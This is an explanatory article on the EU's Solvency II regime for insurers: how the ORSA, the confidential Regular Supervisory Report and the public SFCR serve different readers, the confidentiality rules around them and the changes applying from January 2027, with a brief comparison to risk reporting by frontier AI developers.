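# Solvency II's three layers of risk reporting, and whether frontier AI developers could report the same way

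## One insurer, several reports: the background

Solvency II is the European Union's body of law on the financial soundness of insurers. Under it, an insurer describes its own risks in several reports for different readers. Two of these reports go to the authority that oversees the insurer and stay confidential. One gives the company's own judgement of what could go wrong and how much capital that calls for, and the other gives a detailed account of the business. A third report is public. Each of these is a layer, meaning a report, or part of one, for one audience. The companies that build the most capable AI models now have a similar problem, since they too must decide how much to tell different readers about the same risks.

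### What an insurer owes, and why someone checks

Policyholders pay premiums before they can collect anything, and some never collect. A car owner may pay in January and crash in November, while someone who buys a pension from a life insurer at thirty may wait more than three decades for the first payment. The company holds and invests the money, and the customer has no practical way to check whether enough is left. A company that charges too little can pay old claims out of new premiums for years before outsiders notice.

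Each EU country has a supervisor, a national authority that licenses insurers, receives their confidential reports and can intervene. In Germany this is BaFin, and in the Netherlands it is the central bank, DNB. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) drafts technical rules and guidance for the national supervisors. Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the main aim of insurance regulation and supervision is to adequately protect policyholders and anyone else with a right under an insurance contract. Financial stability and fair markets are further aims, but they must not undermine the main one.

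Supervision begins with the balance sheet, which lists the insurer's assets on one side and its technical provisions on the other. Technical provisions are roughly what the insurer would have to pay another insurer to take over all its contracts today. They cover the claims it can foresee on realistic assumptions. It needs capital to cover the claims and market losses it does not foresee.

That capital is called own funds. Most of it is the excess of assets over liabilities. The directive sorts own funds into three classes, confusingly called "tiers", according to how well they absorb losses both while the company is trading and if it has to close. It also limits how much the weaker classes can count towards the legal requirement.

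### The capital requirement and the solvency ratio

How much capital is enough? The legal answer is the Solvency Capital Requirement, or SCR. Article 101 of the directive, as it appears in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, equates the SCR with the "Value-at-Risk" of the insurer's basic own funds at a confidence level of 99.5% over one year. Value-at-Risk is a standard measure in finance. Let L be the amount of own funds the insurer loses over the next twelve months. The SCR is then the smallest amount x for which

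P(L > x) ≤ 0.005

An insurer that holds exactly its Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) has at most one chance in 200 of losing all of that capital within the year. In a market of 200 such insurers, about one failure a year can be expected if all their calculations are right. People often call this "a once-in-200-years loss", which makes it sound more remote than it is.

Take an invented insurer with assets of €1,000 million. Its technical provisions are €800 million and its other debts €50 million, so €150 million remains. Suppose all of that counts as eligible own funds, and suppose the SCR comes to €100 million. Then:

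solvency ratio = eligible own funds ÷ SCR = 150 ÷ 100 = 150%

Then winter storms cost the company €60 million more than it had provided for. Own funds fall to €90 million and, if the SCR is unchanged, the ratio falls to 90%, which puts the insurer in breach. The law is meant to prompt intervention at this stage, while the insurer still has €90 million more than it owes.

The Minimum Capital Requirement is a lower threshold than the SCR. In this example, it is €35 million. Another €60 million loss would leave own funds of €30 million, and the supervisor should then withdraw the company's licence unless it can bring its funds back up to the minimum within a short period. The European Union describes the steps between the two thresholds as a "ladder of intervention". Supervisors can also raise an individual insurer's SCR through a capital add-on, though the directive reserves this for exceptional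 cases.

The insurer must calculate its SCR at least once a year, monitor it continuously and recalculate it when its risks change significantly. Most insurers use a standard formula, which measures each category of risk separately and then aggregates the results. Some use their own internal model, which the supervisor must first approve.

A ratio of 150% is therefore only as reliable as the model used to calculate it, and it deliberately excludes some risks. Article 101 covers quantifiable risks: underwriting risk in life, non-life and health insurance, market risk, credit risk and operational risk. Operational risk includes legal risk but excludes risks from strategic decisions and reputational damage. An insurer could report a healthy ratio while preparing to expand into a market it does not understand. The directive's drafters accepted that governance rules, rather than capital, may be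 the only proper way to address some risks, which is a large part of the case for written reports alongside the ratio.

### Three pillars

The directive dates from November 2009 but applied only from 1 January 2016, when it replaced 14 earlier directives. It exempts very small insurers that meet certain conditions, including premium income below €5 million a year. Practitioners divide the regime into three pillars. *What is Solvency II?*, from the London insurance market Lloyd's, labels them financial requirements, governance and supervision, and reporting and disclosure.

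Pillar 1 sets the rules on valuation, own funds and the two capital requirements. Pillar 2 covers how the insurer is run: its risk management, internal controls, internal audit and actuarial work, and the fitness of the people in charge. Pillar 3 requires the insurer to report to its supervisor and to the public.

Most of the reports clearly belong to Pillar 3, but the own risk and solvency assessment, or ORSA, is harder to place. In it, the insurer judges for itself what risks it runs and how much capital they require. That amount, called its overall solvency needs, may differ from the SCR. BaFin's *Solvency II* (2016) puts the ORSA in Pillar 2, with the rest of governance. DNB (2023), in its guide to Pillar 3, lists the ORSA among the information that insurers submit to the supervisor. Both are right, because "ORSA" refers to the assessment and, loosely, to the document that results from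 it. The assessment is part of managing the insurer and so belongs to Pillar 2, while the ORSA supervisory report, which gives the supervisor the results, is submitted with the Pillar 3 package.

### The reporting package

The list of what an insurer regularly sends its supervisor is in Article 304 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35, the European Commission's detailed rules under the directive. In the version in force until January 2027, which is in EIOPA's *Elements of the regular supervisory reporting*, it has four items:

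- the Solvency and Financial Condition Report (SFCR), which the insurer must also publish;
- the Regular Supervisory Report (RSR), a detailed confidential account of business, governance, risks, valuation and capital;
- the ORSA supervisory report;
- quantitative templates, which are standard tables of figures, annual and quarterly.

The list also includes the public report, so the supervisor sees everything the public sees and much more. The article also preserves the supervisor's power to ask regularly for other papers prepared by or for the board. The package does not cover emergencies. DNB explains that Dutch insurers must separately report any event that materially changes their activities, risks or solvency.

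The new version of Article 304 keeps the same four items. The table gives the frequencies that apply from 30 January 2027, with article numbers from the amended texts.

| Document | Reader | Frequency under the new rules | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFCR | The public, in two parts: one for policyholders, one for market professionals; also the supervisor | Every year | Directive, Art. 51; Delegated Regulation, Art. 304(1)(a) |
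| RSR | Supervisor only | Every three years, or more often if the supervisor asks; up to five years for small, non-complex insurers with permission | Directive, Art. 35(5a); Delegated Regulation, Art. 304(1)(b) |
| ORSA supervisory report | Supervisor only | After each ORSA: every year, and without delay after a significant change in risk; at least every two years for small, non-complex insurers and some captives | Directive, Art. 45(5) and (6); Delegated Regulation, Art. 304(1)(c) |
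| Quantitative templates | Supervisor; insurers also publish some of them with the SFCR | Every year and every quarter, with exemptions | Directive, Arts. 35 and 35a; Delegated Regulation, Art. 304(1)(d) |

In the table, a captive is an insurer that a company or group owns to insure itself. Under the old text, too, the SFCR is at least annual and an ORSA supervisory report follows each regular ORSA. Insurance groups also file group-level versions of these documents.

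### What changes on 30 January 2027

Two acts bring in the new rules. The first is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which amends the 2009 directive. It entered into force on 28 January 2025, and member states have until 29 January 2027 to write it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Amendments to the Solvency II Directive* (2025). Among other changes, it raises the size below which an insurer can be fully exempt from the regime, with the premium threshold going from €5 million to €15 million.

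The second act, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025), rewrites the detailed rules, including those on the contents of the SFCR and the RSR. The Commission adopted it on 29 October 2025. The Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation of 29 October 2025* (2026) corrected some of the drafting, and the act was published on 18 February 2026 as Delegated Regulation 2026/269. It has been in force since 10 March 2026, according to the law firm Debevoise's briefing *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), but its provisions apply only from 30 January 2027.

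Even that date needs care, because what matters for a report is the period it covers and not the day the insurer files it. EIOPA (2026) set out the sequence in March:

- Reporting for the fourth quarter of 2026, and for the financial year 2026 as a whole, follows the old rules.
- Supervisory reporting follows the new rules from the first quarter of 2027.
- The SFCR for 2026, which insurers publish in 2027, follows the old rules.
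- The SFCR for 2027, which they publish in 2028, is the first to follow the new ones, with its two-part structure and a new audit requirement.

A reader who opens an insurer's public report in the summer of 2027, months after the reform takes effect, should still expect the old format.

The reform also puts fixed deadlines in the directive itself. Insurers will have five weeks after the end of a quarter to submit quarterly information, 16 weeks after the end of the financial year to submit annual information, and 18 weeks to submit the RSR.

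Part of the purpose is to cut paperwork. In the same announcement, EIOPA sent the Commission draft changes that would reduce the number of quarterly templates for an individual insurer by 26% and annual ones by 30%. Insurers would also no longer have to complete the templates due to be dropped, starting with their annual submission for 2026. EIOPA then issued revised guidelines on reporting and disclosure, which accompany its *Final Report on revised ITS on disclosure templates for NSAs* (2026) of 15 July.

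### Why there is more than one reader

If the supervisor receives everything, why publish anything? And if a public report is useful, why not publish the lot?

The supervisor uses the confidential reports to decide whether to ask questions, demand a recovery plan or escalate its intervention. For that it needs to know about the insurer's forecasts, weaknesses and plans that are not yet final. According to DNB, the narrative part of the supervisory report has the same structure as the public one but includes material too detailed or confidential to publish.

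The public report serves market discipline, which BaFin lists under Pillar 3 next to transparency and disclosure. Market discipline is the pressure that customers, investors and business partners put on a company when they can see its risks. Suppose the invented insurer publishes a ratio that has dropped from 150% to 110%. A broker may steer corporate clients to a rival, and bond investors may ask for a higher interest rate. Directors who expect this have a reason to hold more capital or take fewer risks before any supervisor tells them to.

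This only works on readers who understand the report and can move their money elsewhere. An analyst at an investment fund can usually do both. A retired person halfway through a life insurance contract may be able to do neither, and is probably helped more when the supervisor reads the report. The new SFCR makes some allowance for readers who would struggle to understand the full report. Its policyholder part may not exceed five pages and must include a set definition of the SCR, next to the ratio for the current and the previous year.

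The two purposes can also conflict over timing. News of a shortfall might frighten off the customers and investors a company needs in order to recover. Under one rule DNB describes, an insurer that falls significantly short of its SCR must make an interim public disclosure if it then fails to submit a realistic recovery plan within two months. This gives the supervisor a chance to fix the problem before the insurer has to disclose it.

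People who design reporting for AI companies face the same question about audiences. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A risk report is the developer's argument, made for one model or at regular intervals, about how large those risks are. A government official deciding whether to step in and an outside evaluator checking the developer's reasoning would both want the full argument, with the test results. But a passage explaining how testers got past a model's safeguards is as useful to an attacker as to an official. If the developer removes such passages from the public version, ordinary readers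 have to trust that those passages support the conclusion, unless someone who has read them can confirm that they do.

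## The own risk assessment and the report only the supervisor sees

Of the documents an insurer sends its supervisor, the ORSA supervisory report comes closest to a frank self-assessment. In it, the insurer has to explain whether the capital the law requires is right for its business. The standard formula cannot show this, because it applies the same method to a Portuguese motor insurer and a Finnish life insurer.

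### Three things with one name

People in the industry use "the ORSA" to mean the assessment process, the report to the supervisor, or the file that documents the process.

The own risk assessment starts with a process in which staff from across the company identify its risks, estimate how bad they could get and work out what capital or other protection the company needs against them. Under EIOPA's *Guidelines on own risk and solvency assessment* (2015), an insurer that only produces a report or fills in templates has not met the requirement. The guidelines have applied since January 2016, and national supervisors must follow them or explain to EIOPA why they don't.

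The record is the working file, and it stays with the insurer unless the supervisor asks for it. EIOPA expects it to be detailed enough for a qualified outsider to evaluate the assessment. It should cover the risks considered, the assumptions and the reasons for them, the stress tests, the allowance for unreliable data, any plans to raise capital, and how the board challenged the work. A stress test calculates what one bad event, such as a 40% fall in share prices, would do to the insurer's finances.

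The insurer must send a report to the supervisor and also tell relevant staff at least the results and conclusions once the board has approved them. If the internal report is detailed enough, the insurer may send the same document to the supervisor, in which case there are no separate versions to check against each other.

### What the insurer must judge

Article 45 of the directive requires the insurer to assess at least its overall solvency needs, its continuous compliance with the capital rules, and how far its risks depart from the assumptions behind the SCR. This describes the version in force until 30 January 2027, which is in EIOPA's *Own risk and solvency assessment*.

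The insurer must consider its risks, its strategy and the limits its board has set on risk-taking when it assesses its overall solvency needs. Article 262 of the current Delegated Regulation, in EIOPA's *Overall solvency needs*, requires the assessment to be forward-looking, so it includes risks the company could face later as well as those it has now. Under the guidelines, it must also cover every material risk, whether or not the risk can be quantified.

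Holding capital is only one way to deal with a risk. Suppose an insurer sells half its policies through one bank, which might switch to a rival. More capital would do little about that, but the insurer could negotiate a longer contract or find other distributors. EIOPA accepts such measures provided the insurer explains which risks it is managing this way and why.

The insurer also chooses its methods. Some insurers use simple stress tests, while others build an economic capital model, a statistical model of the company's possible losses. This model doesn't have to meet the conditions for an internal model used to calculate the SCR. The insurer can also choose its own time horizon and confidence level. *Stepping stones to ORSA* (Clarke and Phelan, 2015) gives the example of a company that wants enough capital for a 1-in-100 event over five years, whereas the SCR covers a 1-in-200 event over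 one year.

The company's standard sounds laxer, but it is probably stricter. Imagine an insurer that tops its capital up to exactly the SCR every January, so that it has a 0.5% chance of losing all of it in any one year. If the years are independent, its chance of doing so at least once in five years is

1 − 0.995⁵ ≈ 2.5%

The company in the example has set itself a limit of 1% over the same period.

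Continuous compliance, a narrower matter, requires an insurer to look ahead over its whole business planning period, because it can meet its SCR on 31 December and miss it in March. It must consider how its risks may change and when it will lose parts of its own funds. A company with a solvency ratio of 150% might get a fifth of its own funds from a long-term loan that ranks behind policyholders' claims. If the loan falls due in two years and the company cannot replace it, the ratio drops to 120% even if the insurance business makes no loss.

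The insurer has less freedom in this part of the assessment than in assessing its overall solvency needs. It must use Solvency II valuation principles, and its actuaries must advise on whether the technical provisions will keep meeting the rules. Some insurers make permitted adjustments to the interest rates they use to value their liabilities. Article 45 requires them to test their compliance with the capital requirements with and without those adjustments, which shows how much of their apparent strength comes from them.

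Finally, the insurer compares its own risks with the assumptions behind the SCR. EIOPA has published these assumptions for the standard formula. For example, the formula requires no capital for spread risk on EU governments' bonds, which is the risk that the bonds lose value because investors demand a higher return for lending to those governments. An insurer with most of its money in one EU country's government bonds therefore has a risk that its SCR doesn't cover. Other insurers may find that the formula overstates a risk.

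The insurer can begin with a qualitative comparison and stop there if it finds no significant difference. If it finds one, EIOPA expects it to consider a remedy. The insurer could reduce the risk, bring its business closer to what the formula assumes, apply to use parameters based on its own data where the rules allow this, or develop an internal model.

EIOPA advises against subtracting the SCR from the insurer's own capital figure and treating the gap as the error in the formula, because the two amounts are not readily comparable. An insurer may want more capital than the SCR merely because it is aiming for a high credit rating, or less because it has counted on management actions that would reduce its risks. The gap is hard to interpret without knowing the methods behind the insurer's figure.

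Article 45 rules out using the ORSA to calculate a capital requirement, so an insurer can conclude that it needs more capital than its SCR without automatically raising its legal requirement. This removes one reason to understate the figure, but an insurer may still have others, since the supervisor reads the figure and may act on it.

### What the ORSA must add from 2027

From 30 January 2027, the amended Article 45 adds to the assessment an analysis of the economy and financial markets, including interest rates, inflation, pandemics and climate change. The insurer must also assess whether it could pay its debts as they fall due under stress, because a company can own more than it owes and still lack the cash to pay.

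A supervisor that gives its reasons will also be able to require an insurer to analyse how trouble in the wider financial system might affect it, and how its own activities might become a source of such trouble. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from this analysis. Where a separate authority oversees financial stability, the supervisor must share with it the findings from assessing the ORSAs. Some of what an insurer reports in confidence will therefore reach a second authority, but still not the public.

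A new Article 45a requires every insurer to assess whether its exposure to climate change is material. Insurers with material exposure must specify at least two long-term scenarios, one with warming below 2°C and one with significantly more, and analyse their effect on the business at least every three years. Small and non-complex insurers are exempt from the scenario requirements.

### The board, and when to repeat the assessment

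Risk specialists do most of the work on an ORSA, but the board is responsible for it. Under the 2015 guidelines, the board approves the written policy for the assessment, directs how staff carry it out and challenges the results. It should also question the assumptions behind the SCR. The board then approves the company's capital plans, which must include alternatives in case conditions are worse than expected.

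Article 45 makes the ORSA an integral part of business strategy and requires the insurer to take it into account in its strategic decisions on an ongoing basis. EIOPA expects insurers to use the results in at least capital management, business planning and product design. It also expects an insurer to use the ORSA to consider any major decision that may affect its risks or own funds before making that decision. The insurer does not have to carry out a full new assessment each time, as it can work out how the decision would change the results of the last one.

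Suppose the invented insurer from the previous section wants to start insuring offshore wind farms. Before the board agrees, it should know how one severe storm would affect both the new policies and the existing household policies on the same coast, and whether the company could still meet its SCR afterwards. If the risk is too high, the board can buy more reinsurance, write fewer policies or drop the idea.

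Entering the new market brings a further duty, because both the old and the new text of Article 45 require an ORSA "without any delay" after a significant change in the insurer's risk profile. If the wind business starts in May, the insurer should not wait for the next regular ORSA in December.

The directive does not define a significant change. EIOPA gives examples:

- starting a new line of business;
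- major amendments to reinsurance arrangements or approved risk limits;
- transferring a portfolio of contracts;
- changing the internal model;
- a major change in the mix of assets.

External events can have the same effect, and insurers are expected to use their past stress tests to judge which ones do. Because insurers make this judgement themselves, a company that expects an unwelcome result has some reason to decide that nothing significant has happened. The guidelines partly address this by requiring each insurer to describe in advance, in its ORSA policy, the circumstances that would trigger an unscheduled assessment. A supervisor can later compare what the company did with that policy.

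### What goes to the supervisor

The contents of the ORSA supervisory report are in Article 306 of the Delegated Regulation. In the version last updated in 2022, which is in EIOPA's *Own-risk and solvency assessment supervisory report*, the insurer must present:

- the qualitative and quantitative results of the ORSA, and the conclusions it has drawn from them;
- the methods and main assumptions it used;
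- its overall solvency needs, compared with the regulatory capital requirements and with its own funds;
- an account of how far the SCR fails to reflect its quantifiable risks, with figures where it has found significant deviations.

The supervisor therefore gets the comparison between the insurer's own figure and the legal one, and the methods needed to understand it. Under Article 312 of the same regulation, in the text that applies until 30 January 2027, the insurer must send the report within two weeks of concluding the assessment. Because the deadline depends on when each insurer finishes, reports from different insurers can arrive at different times of year.

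The report has no standard form. The law sets the questions, and the insurer decides how to answer them and how to present the answers. This suits a document meant to show how the company thinks, since a detailed template would encourage every insurer to think about the same risks in the same way. But it also makes it hard for a supervisor to compare 50 reports and rank the companies. One insurer may project its capital over three years and another over five, and they may define a bad year differently. The standard tables in the quantitative templates are much better for comparisons.

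When EIOPA consulted on the guidelines in 2014, it received nineteen responses besides the opinion of its own stakeholder group. Some respondents complained that the draft guidelines on documentation and stress testing went beyond what EU law prescribed. Others feared that smaller insurers would struggle with the work. EIOPA replied that insurers could in principle choose their methods, provided the methods suited the purpose, but that no company could claim to be properly prepared if it left out highly unfavourable scenarios. It also accepted that a small insurer with simple risks should not need an assessment more complex than its SCR calculation.

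The argument returned in a milder form in April 2026, when EIOPA (2026) proposed shortening 13 sets of guidelines, including those on the ORSA. *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026) reports that about 83 of the 294 guidelines would be deleted, some because the revised law makes them redundant and others because insurers already do what they recommend. The revised set is due to take effect on 30 January 2027. Hadjistyllis, summarising the Actuarial Association of Europe's response, warned that consistent practice may exist because of the guidelines and may not last without them. That worry is reasonable for the ORSA, because so much of its working detail comes from guidelines, though the duties in Article 45 would remain if some of them were deleted.

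### What the public learns, and what early reviews found

The public gets a description of the ORSA but not necessarily its results. Barnett Waddingham's *SFCR* (2017), a consultancy's review of the first public reports, lists what insurers had to disclose: the ORSA process and how it fits into the organisation and its decisions, how often they review and approve the assessment, how they determined their solvency needs, and how their capital management and risk management interact. An insurer could meet these requirements by explaining that it runs stress tests over its five-year business plan, without publishing the results.

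Starting with the SFCR for 2027, one conclusion from the assessment will become public. The insurer must state in the report's professional part whether its climate assessment found a material exposure and, where relevant, whether it has taken any action.

Early reporting was patchy, both confidential and public. Many insurers rehearsed the ORSA in 2014 and 2015, before Solvency II applied, in a "best efforts" exercise with a different name and more limited requirements. In August 2015, Clarke and Phelan, consultants at the actuarial firm Milliman, reported that many national supervisors had criticised insurers for leaving key risks out of their 2014 assessments. Companies generally ignored risks that the SCR calculation does not cover, or failed to consider future and emerging ones. This happened even in the United Kingdom and Ireland, where insurers already had to assess their appetite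 for risk regularly.

Supervisors also commonly complained that the assessments were not really the companies' own. Insurers had concentrated on the modules of the legal capital calculation without adjusting them to their actual risks. Clarke and Phelan report these complaints only in general terms, without saying how many companies fell short, and these were first attempts. Still, the ORSA exists to prevent this fault, since an insurer that copies the official formula cannot discover where the formula is wrong.

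The public descriptions followed in 2017, most of them in late May. In Barnett Waddingham's review, fewer than half of the insurers explained how they had determined their own solvency needs, and most of those gave only short, high-level comments. Ten percent wrote nothing about the link between the ORSA and business decisions. Most stated only that the ORSA feeds into decisions, while some described actions they had taken during the year because of it. The review doesn't give the number of reports behind its percentages, so the exact figures deserve little weight. They also describe a first year, and the consultants expected insurers to provide more information over time.

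### Why the report has a private reader

An insurer might conclude in its ORSA that it would breach its SCR within a month if its largest reinsurer failed. The supervisor can act on that warning, but the insurer would probably soften it if it expected customers to read it. Professional secrecy, the supervisor's legal duty to keep such information confidential, therefore makes it easier for the insurer to be candid. Secrecy can also hide a weak assessment. If the insurer forgot about the reinsurer, no analyst or journalist would notice, so the design depends on the supervisor to catch the omission. The ORSA falls within the supervisory review under Article 36 of the directive, so the supervisor can question the methods, demand more information and press the insurer to improve. If the insurer's risks depart significantly from the assumptions behind its SCR, the supervisor can in exceptional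 cases impose a capital add-on. The feedback on the 2014 trials is some evidence that supervisors read critically, since they found omissions that a public description of the process would hardly have revealed. But outsiders usually can't tell how closely a supervisor read a particular report.

In the United States, the ORSA law itself makes the report confidential. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators, adopted a model act in 2012 for the states to enact. It requires larger insurers to file an ORSA summary report with their lead state regulator every year. The summary covers how the company manages risk, its assessment of its main exposures, and its group's current and future capital. The model act treats the report as proprietary and as containing trade secrets. The public cannot get it through open-records requests, and people who sue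 the insurer cannot obtain it or use it in evidence. The regulator may use it in its own regulatory or legal action, but otherwise needs the insurer's written consent to make it public.

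## The Regular Supervisory Report

The RSR gives supervisors the background on a company that they need to judge its ORSA. If an insurer forecasts that its capital will stay above the SCR for five years, the forecast's credibility depends on which policies the insurer plans to sell, how accurate its earlier forecasts were and whether its internal auditors trust the data.

Until 30 January 2027, Articles 307 to 311 of Delegated Regulation 2015/35 set out the contents of the RSR, under five headings that match those of the public SFCR. The new rules delete Article 309, on the risk profile, and move part of it into Article 311. An RSR for the financial year 2026 still follows the old text.

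### What only the supervisor sees

The heading "business and performance" covers the insurer's plans. Article 307, in EIOPA's *Business and performance*, requires the insurer to describe its competitive position, objectives and strategies, with time frames. It must also project its underwriting performance, meaning what it makes or loses on the insurance itself, and its investment performance, with its assumptions about interest and exchange rates. The new text keeps these requirements. Suppose a motor insurer plans to cut its prices for two years to win customers from a rival. The supervisor needs to know because the cuts will use up capital, but if the rival found out, it could cut its own prices first.

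The old Article 307 also requires the insurer to compare the results of each line of business with its projections and explain the differences. A supervisor who reads several of these comparisons can tell whether the managers are habitually optimistic. From 2027 the RSR no longer has to include these comparisons. The new SFCR gives underwriting performance only as a total for the year, next to the previous year's.

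The supervisor learns about specific people and problems in an insurer's governance, while the public report mostly describes its structure. Under Article 308, in EIOPA's *System of governance*, the insurer lists the people responsible for its key functions, such as risk management and internal audit. It reports the pay entitlements of its board members, while the SFCR describes only the pay policy and practices. It also summarises the material findings of its internal audits, its response to them, and the audits it plans to do next. If auditors discovered that one office had been recording claims three months late, readers of the SFCR would learn that the company has an audit function, but the supervisor would also learn about the late claims and whether anyone had fixed the problem.

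Under the reformed text on EUR-Lex, the European Union's law database, this part of the report must also cover material failures of the insurer's internal controls, material compliance problems, and any unresolved audit issues. If the insurer's compliance staff did not do work they had planned, the insurer must explain why.

Article 309, in EIOPA's *Risk profile*, requires separate information on underwriting, market, credit, liquidity and operational risk, and on any other material risk. The supervisor receives a complete list of the insurer's assets, the exposures the insurer expects to take on over its planning period, and the protection it is considering buying. Reinsurers would like to know what protection an insurer is considering, because one that badly needs cover may pay more for it.

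The SFCR and the RSR sometimes give the same fact in different detail. Insurers count as capital some of the profit they expect from premiums that existing customers have not yet paid. According to EIOPA, the SFCR gives the total and the RSR breaks it down by line of business. The supervisor can then see whether all of it depends on one product that customers could cancel. The reform keeps this division. Some stress test results are public, because the current SFCR must include the outcomes for material risks.

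The fourth heading is valuation. Under the old Article 310 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2015), the insurer describes its assumptions about how policyholders will behave and what its own managers will do. These assumptions can considerably change the size of its liabilities. A life insurer that has guaranteed savers 3% a year might assume that a tenth of them will leave early. If market rates then fall to 1%, almost nobody leaves, and the insurer has to pay the guarantee to more people than it expected.

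The new Article 310 replaces those two items with a broader one. The insurer must describe in detail the most relevant assumptions behind its best estimate, which is the probability-weighted average of its future payments and the main part of its technical provisions. It must also show how sensitive the estimate is to changes, and report any back testing, which compares past estimates with what happened. The public gets the amounts, the main assumptions and a description of the uncertainty.

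EIOPA's *Final report on revised Guidelines on reporting and public disclosure* (2026) adds detail to RSRs under the new rules, including changes in the rate at which customers cancel and any significant deficiencies in the data. It also covers insurers that would breach their SCR without the permitted adjustments to the interest rates they use for valuation. The new SFCR must show how removing the adjustments would affect the insurer's capital, so an analyst could work out that it would fall short. In the RSR, the insurer must also analyse what it could do to recover.

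Capital management is the last heading and the most sensitive. Article 311, in EIOPA's *Capital management*, covers the expected development of the insurer's own funds and capital requirements, its capital plans under stress, and any intention to repay or raise capital. The insurer must report any reasonably foreseeable risk that it will breach the SCR or the Minimum Capital Requirement, and how it plans to stay compliant. If the invented insurer with the 150% ratio expected to fall to 95% in two years unless it could sell new shares, it would have to include this in the RSR. The SFCR covers breaches that have already happened, their causes and the remedies, so its readers would learn of this breach only if the share sale failed.

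### A full report every three years, and figures in between

Under the old Article 312, an insurer submits a full RSR at least every three years, within 14 weeks of the end of its financial year. The supervisor can require one for any year. In years without a full report, the insurer must still report material changes under the same five headings and briefly explain their causes and effects. An insurer that filed a full RSR for 2023 and bought a rival's pension contracts in 2024 would have to report the purchase for 2024 rather than wait for the 2026 RSR.

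The European Commission defines information as material if leaving it out or misstating it could influence the supervisor's decisions or judgement. The insurer therefore has to guess what would matter to the supervisor. This test is harder to apply than a fixed threshold, but also harder to evade.

The full report currently opens the same way, with a summary that must highlight material changes and include information on the ORSA, as EIOPA sets out. The new Article 304 no longer requires this summary. The yearly update remains, but the insurer will compare its situation with the latest information it has submitted. That should make small updates easier to write, though a supervisor may have to read several documents to understand the insurer's full situation.

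Some insurers can also file a full RSR less often than every three years. Those that qualify as small and non-complex, which the European Parliament says requires only a notification, get the reform's lighter reporting rules automatically. Others need the supervisor's approval. Under the new Article 327b on EUR-Lex, an applicant must normally have no more than €12 billion of life technical provisions, €2 billion of annual non-life premiums and 5% of its home market, though the supervisor can waive these size limits if the company's risk is low enough. The supervisor must also be satisfied with the other two layers of the insurer's reporting, the SFCR and the quantitative templates, and have no unresolved material concerns about the last RSR.

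The templates supply the figures. Over a three-year cycle, an insurer without exemptions submits twelve quarterly sets and three annual ones, so the supervisor's figures are much more recent than the narrative. A falling solvency ratio will show up in the templates within weeks, but the supervisor may have to wait for the next report or a phone call to learn why it fell.

Some of the narrative exists only to explain the tables. In one reinsurance template, the insurer chooses a type of underwriting model from a list. If it chooses "Other", EIOPA expects it to explain in the RSR which model it used. The insurer should also use the RSR to describe material off-balance-sheet items that the relevant template leaves out.

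### Who may pass the information on

Article 64 of the 2009 directive, in the text in force until 30 January 2027, imposes professional secrecy on everyone who works or has worked for a supervisor, and on auditors and experts who act for it. They may not disclose confidential information they receive while performing their duties, except in summary or aggregate form that does not identify individual insurers. For example, BaFin could publish the average solvency ratio it expects for German life insurers next year, but could not name a company that expects to fall below 100%.

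The duty of confidentiality covers both the RSR and the ORSA supervisory report, with exceptions for cases under criminal law and for insurers that are bankrupt or being wound up by a court. Confidential information about such an insurer may be disclosed in civil or commercial proceedings, unless it concerns third parties who took part in attempts to rescue the company.

Supervisors may also share information with other authorities. Under Article 65, they can exchange it with supervisors in other member states, who are then bound by the same duty of secrecy. Article 66 allows cooperation agreements with authorities outside the EU if those authorities guarantee equivalent protection. Under Article 67, a supervisor may use the information it receives only for certain purposes, such as checking an insurer's compliance, imposing sanctions or defending its decisions in court. Articles 68 to 70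 set conditions for sharing with bodies such as bank supervisors, liquidators, central banks and finance ministries.

Much of this exchange concerns groups that operate in several countries, whose supervisors coordinate oversight in forums called colleges. XPRIMM's *EIOPA updates guidelines to facilitate information-sharing within supervisory colleges* (2026) reports that EIOPA revised its guidelines on these exchanges in April. According to the European Parliament, the amended directive also strengthens cooperation between an insurer's home supervisor and supervisors in the other countries where it sells policies. More officials may therefore see what an insurer reports, but its customers and competitors still won't.

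The directive does not define "confidential information". The leading judgment on a similar phrase is *Baumeister* (C-15/16), an investment-services case that the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in June 2018. An investor who had lost money in a fraud at the German firm Phoenix Kapitaldienst asked BaFin for documents from its file on the firm, including a special audit report, and BaFin refused.

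The Court held that information in a supervisor's file is not automatically confidential. It is confidential if it is not public and disclosing it would probably harm the interests of whoever supplied it, the interests of third parties, or the proper functioning of supervision. The authority must apply this test when it considers the request, regardless of how the document was labelled when it arrived.

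The Court also held that business secrets normally lose their protection once they are five years old, unless the party relying on secrecy shows that they are still essential to its commercial position or someone else's. That presumption does not apply to information that is confidential for other reasons, such as protecting the supervisor's methods. Member states may still protect whole files or open up the parts that are not confidential.

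The secrecy provision in the insurance directive has very similar wording, so the reasoning probably applies to insurers too, although the Court was not ruling on one. If an RSR from 2020 described a plan to raise prices in 2022, the company would have trouble arguing in 2026 that the plan is still a business secret. BaFin might still refuse to release the report on the ground that insurers would write less candidly if they expected their reports to become public after five years. Under *Baumeister*, the supervisor must justify such a refusal, but no one has an automatic right to read an old RSR.

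### The duplication problem

Insurers have complained for years that they have to write the same thing several times. EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on proposals for Solvency II 2020 Review* (2019) records a comment that there is "a large amount of duplication between the RSR and SFCR". The respondent proposed limiting the SFCR to what the public needs, which would shorten the public report and leave the confidential one unchanged. Another respondent blamed the reports' shared structure, saying it makes the public report follow supervisors' interests, for example in governance. A third put the average length of the SFCR at over 100 pages and its overall cost in the millions of euros.

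EIOPA agreed that the structure led to repetition, but it also blamed the companies, which often padded their reports by restating legal requirements. That criticism was fair, because a company can describe its risk management system, as the rules require, without copying out a handbook.

When the Commission later rewrote the detailed rules, it addressed a different overlap. Recital 46 of Delegated Regulation 2026/269 says that the RSR's narrative may repeat what the supervisor already has in the quantitative templates or the ORSA supervisory report, which raises costs "without clear added value for supervision". The recital therefore limits the narrative to what supervision needs. The table lists the main cuts, with article numbers from the old and new texts.

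| In the old RSR | Under the new rules |
|---|---|
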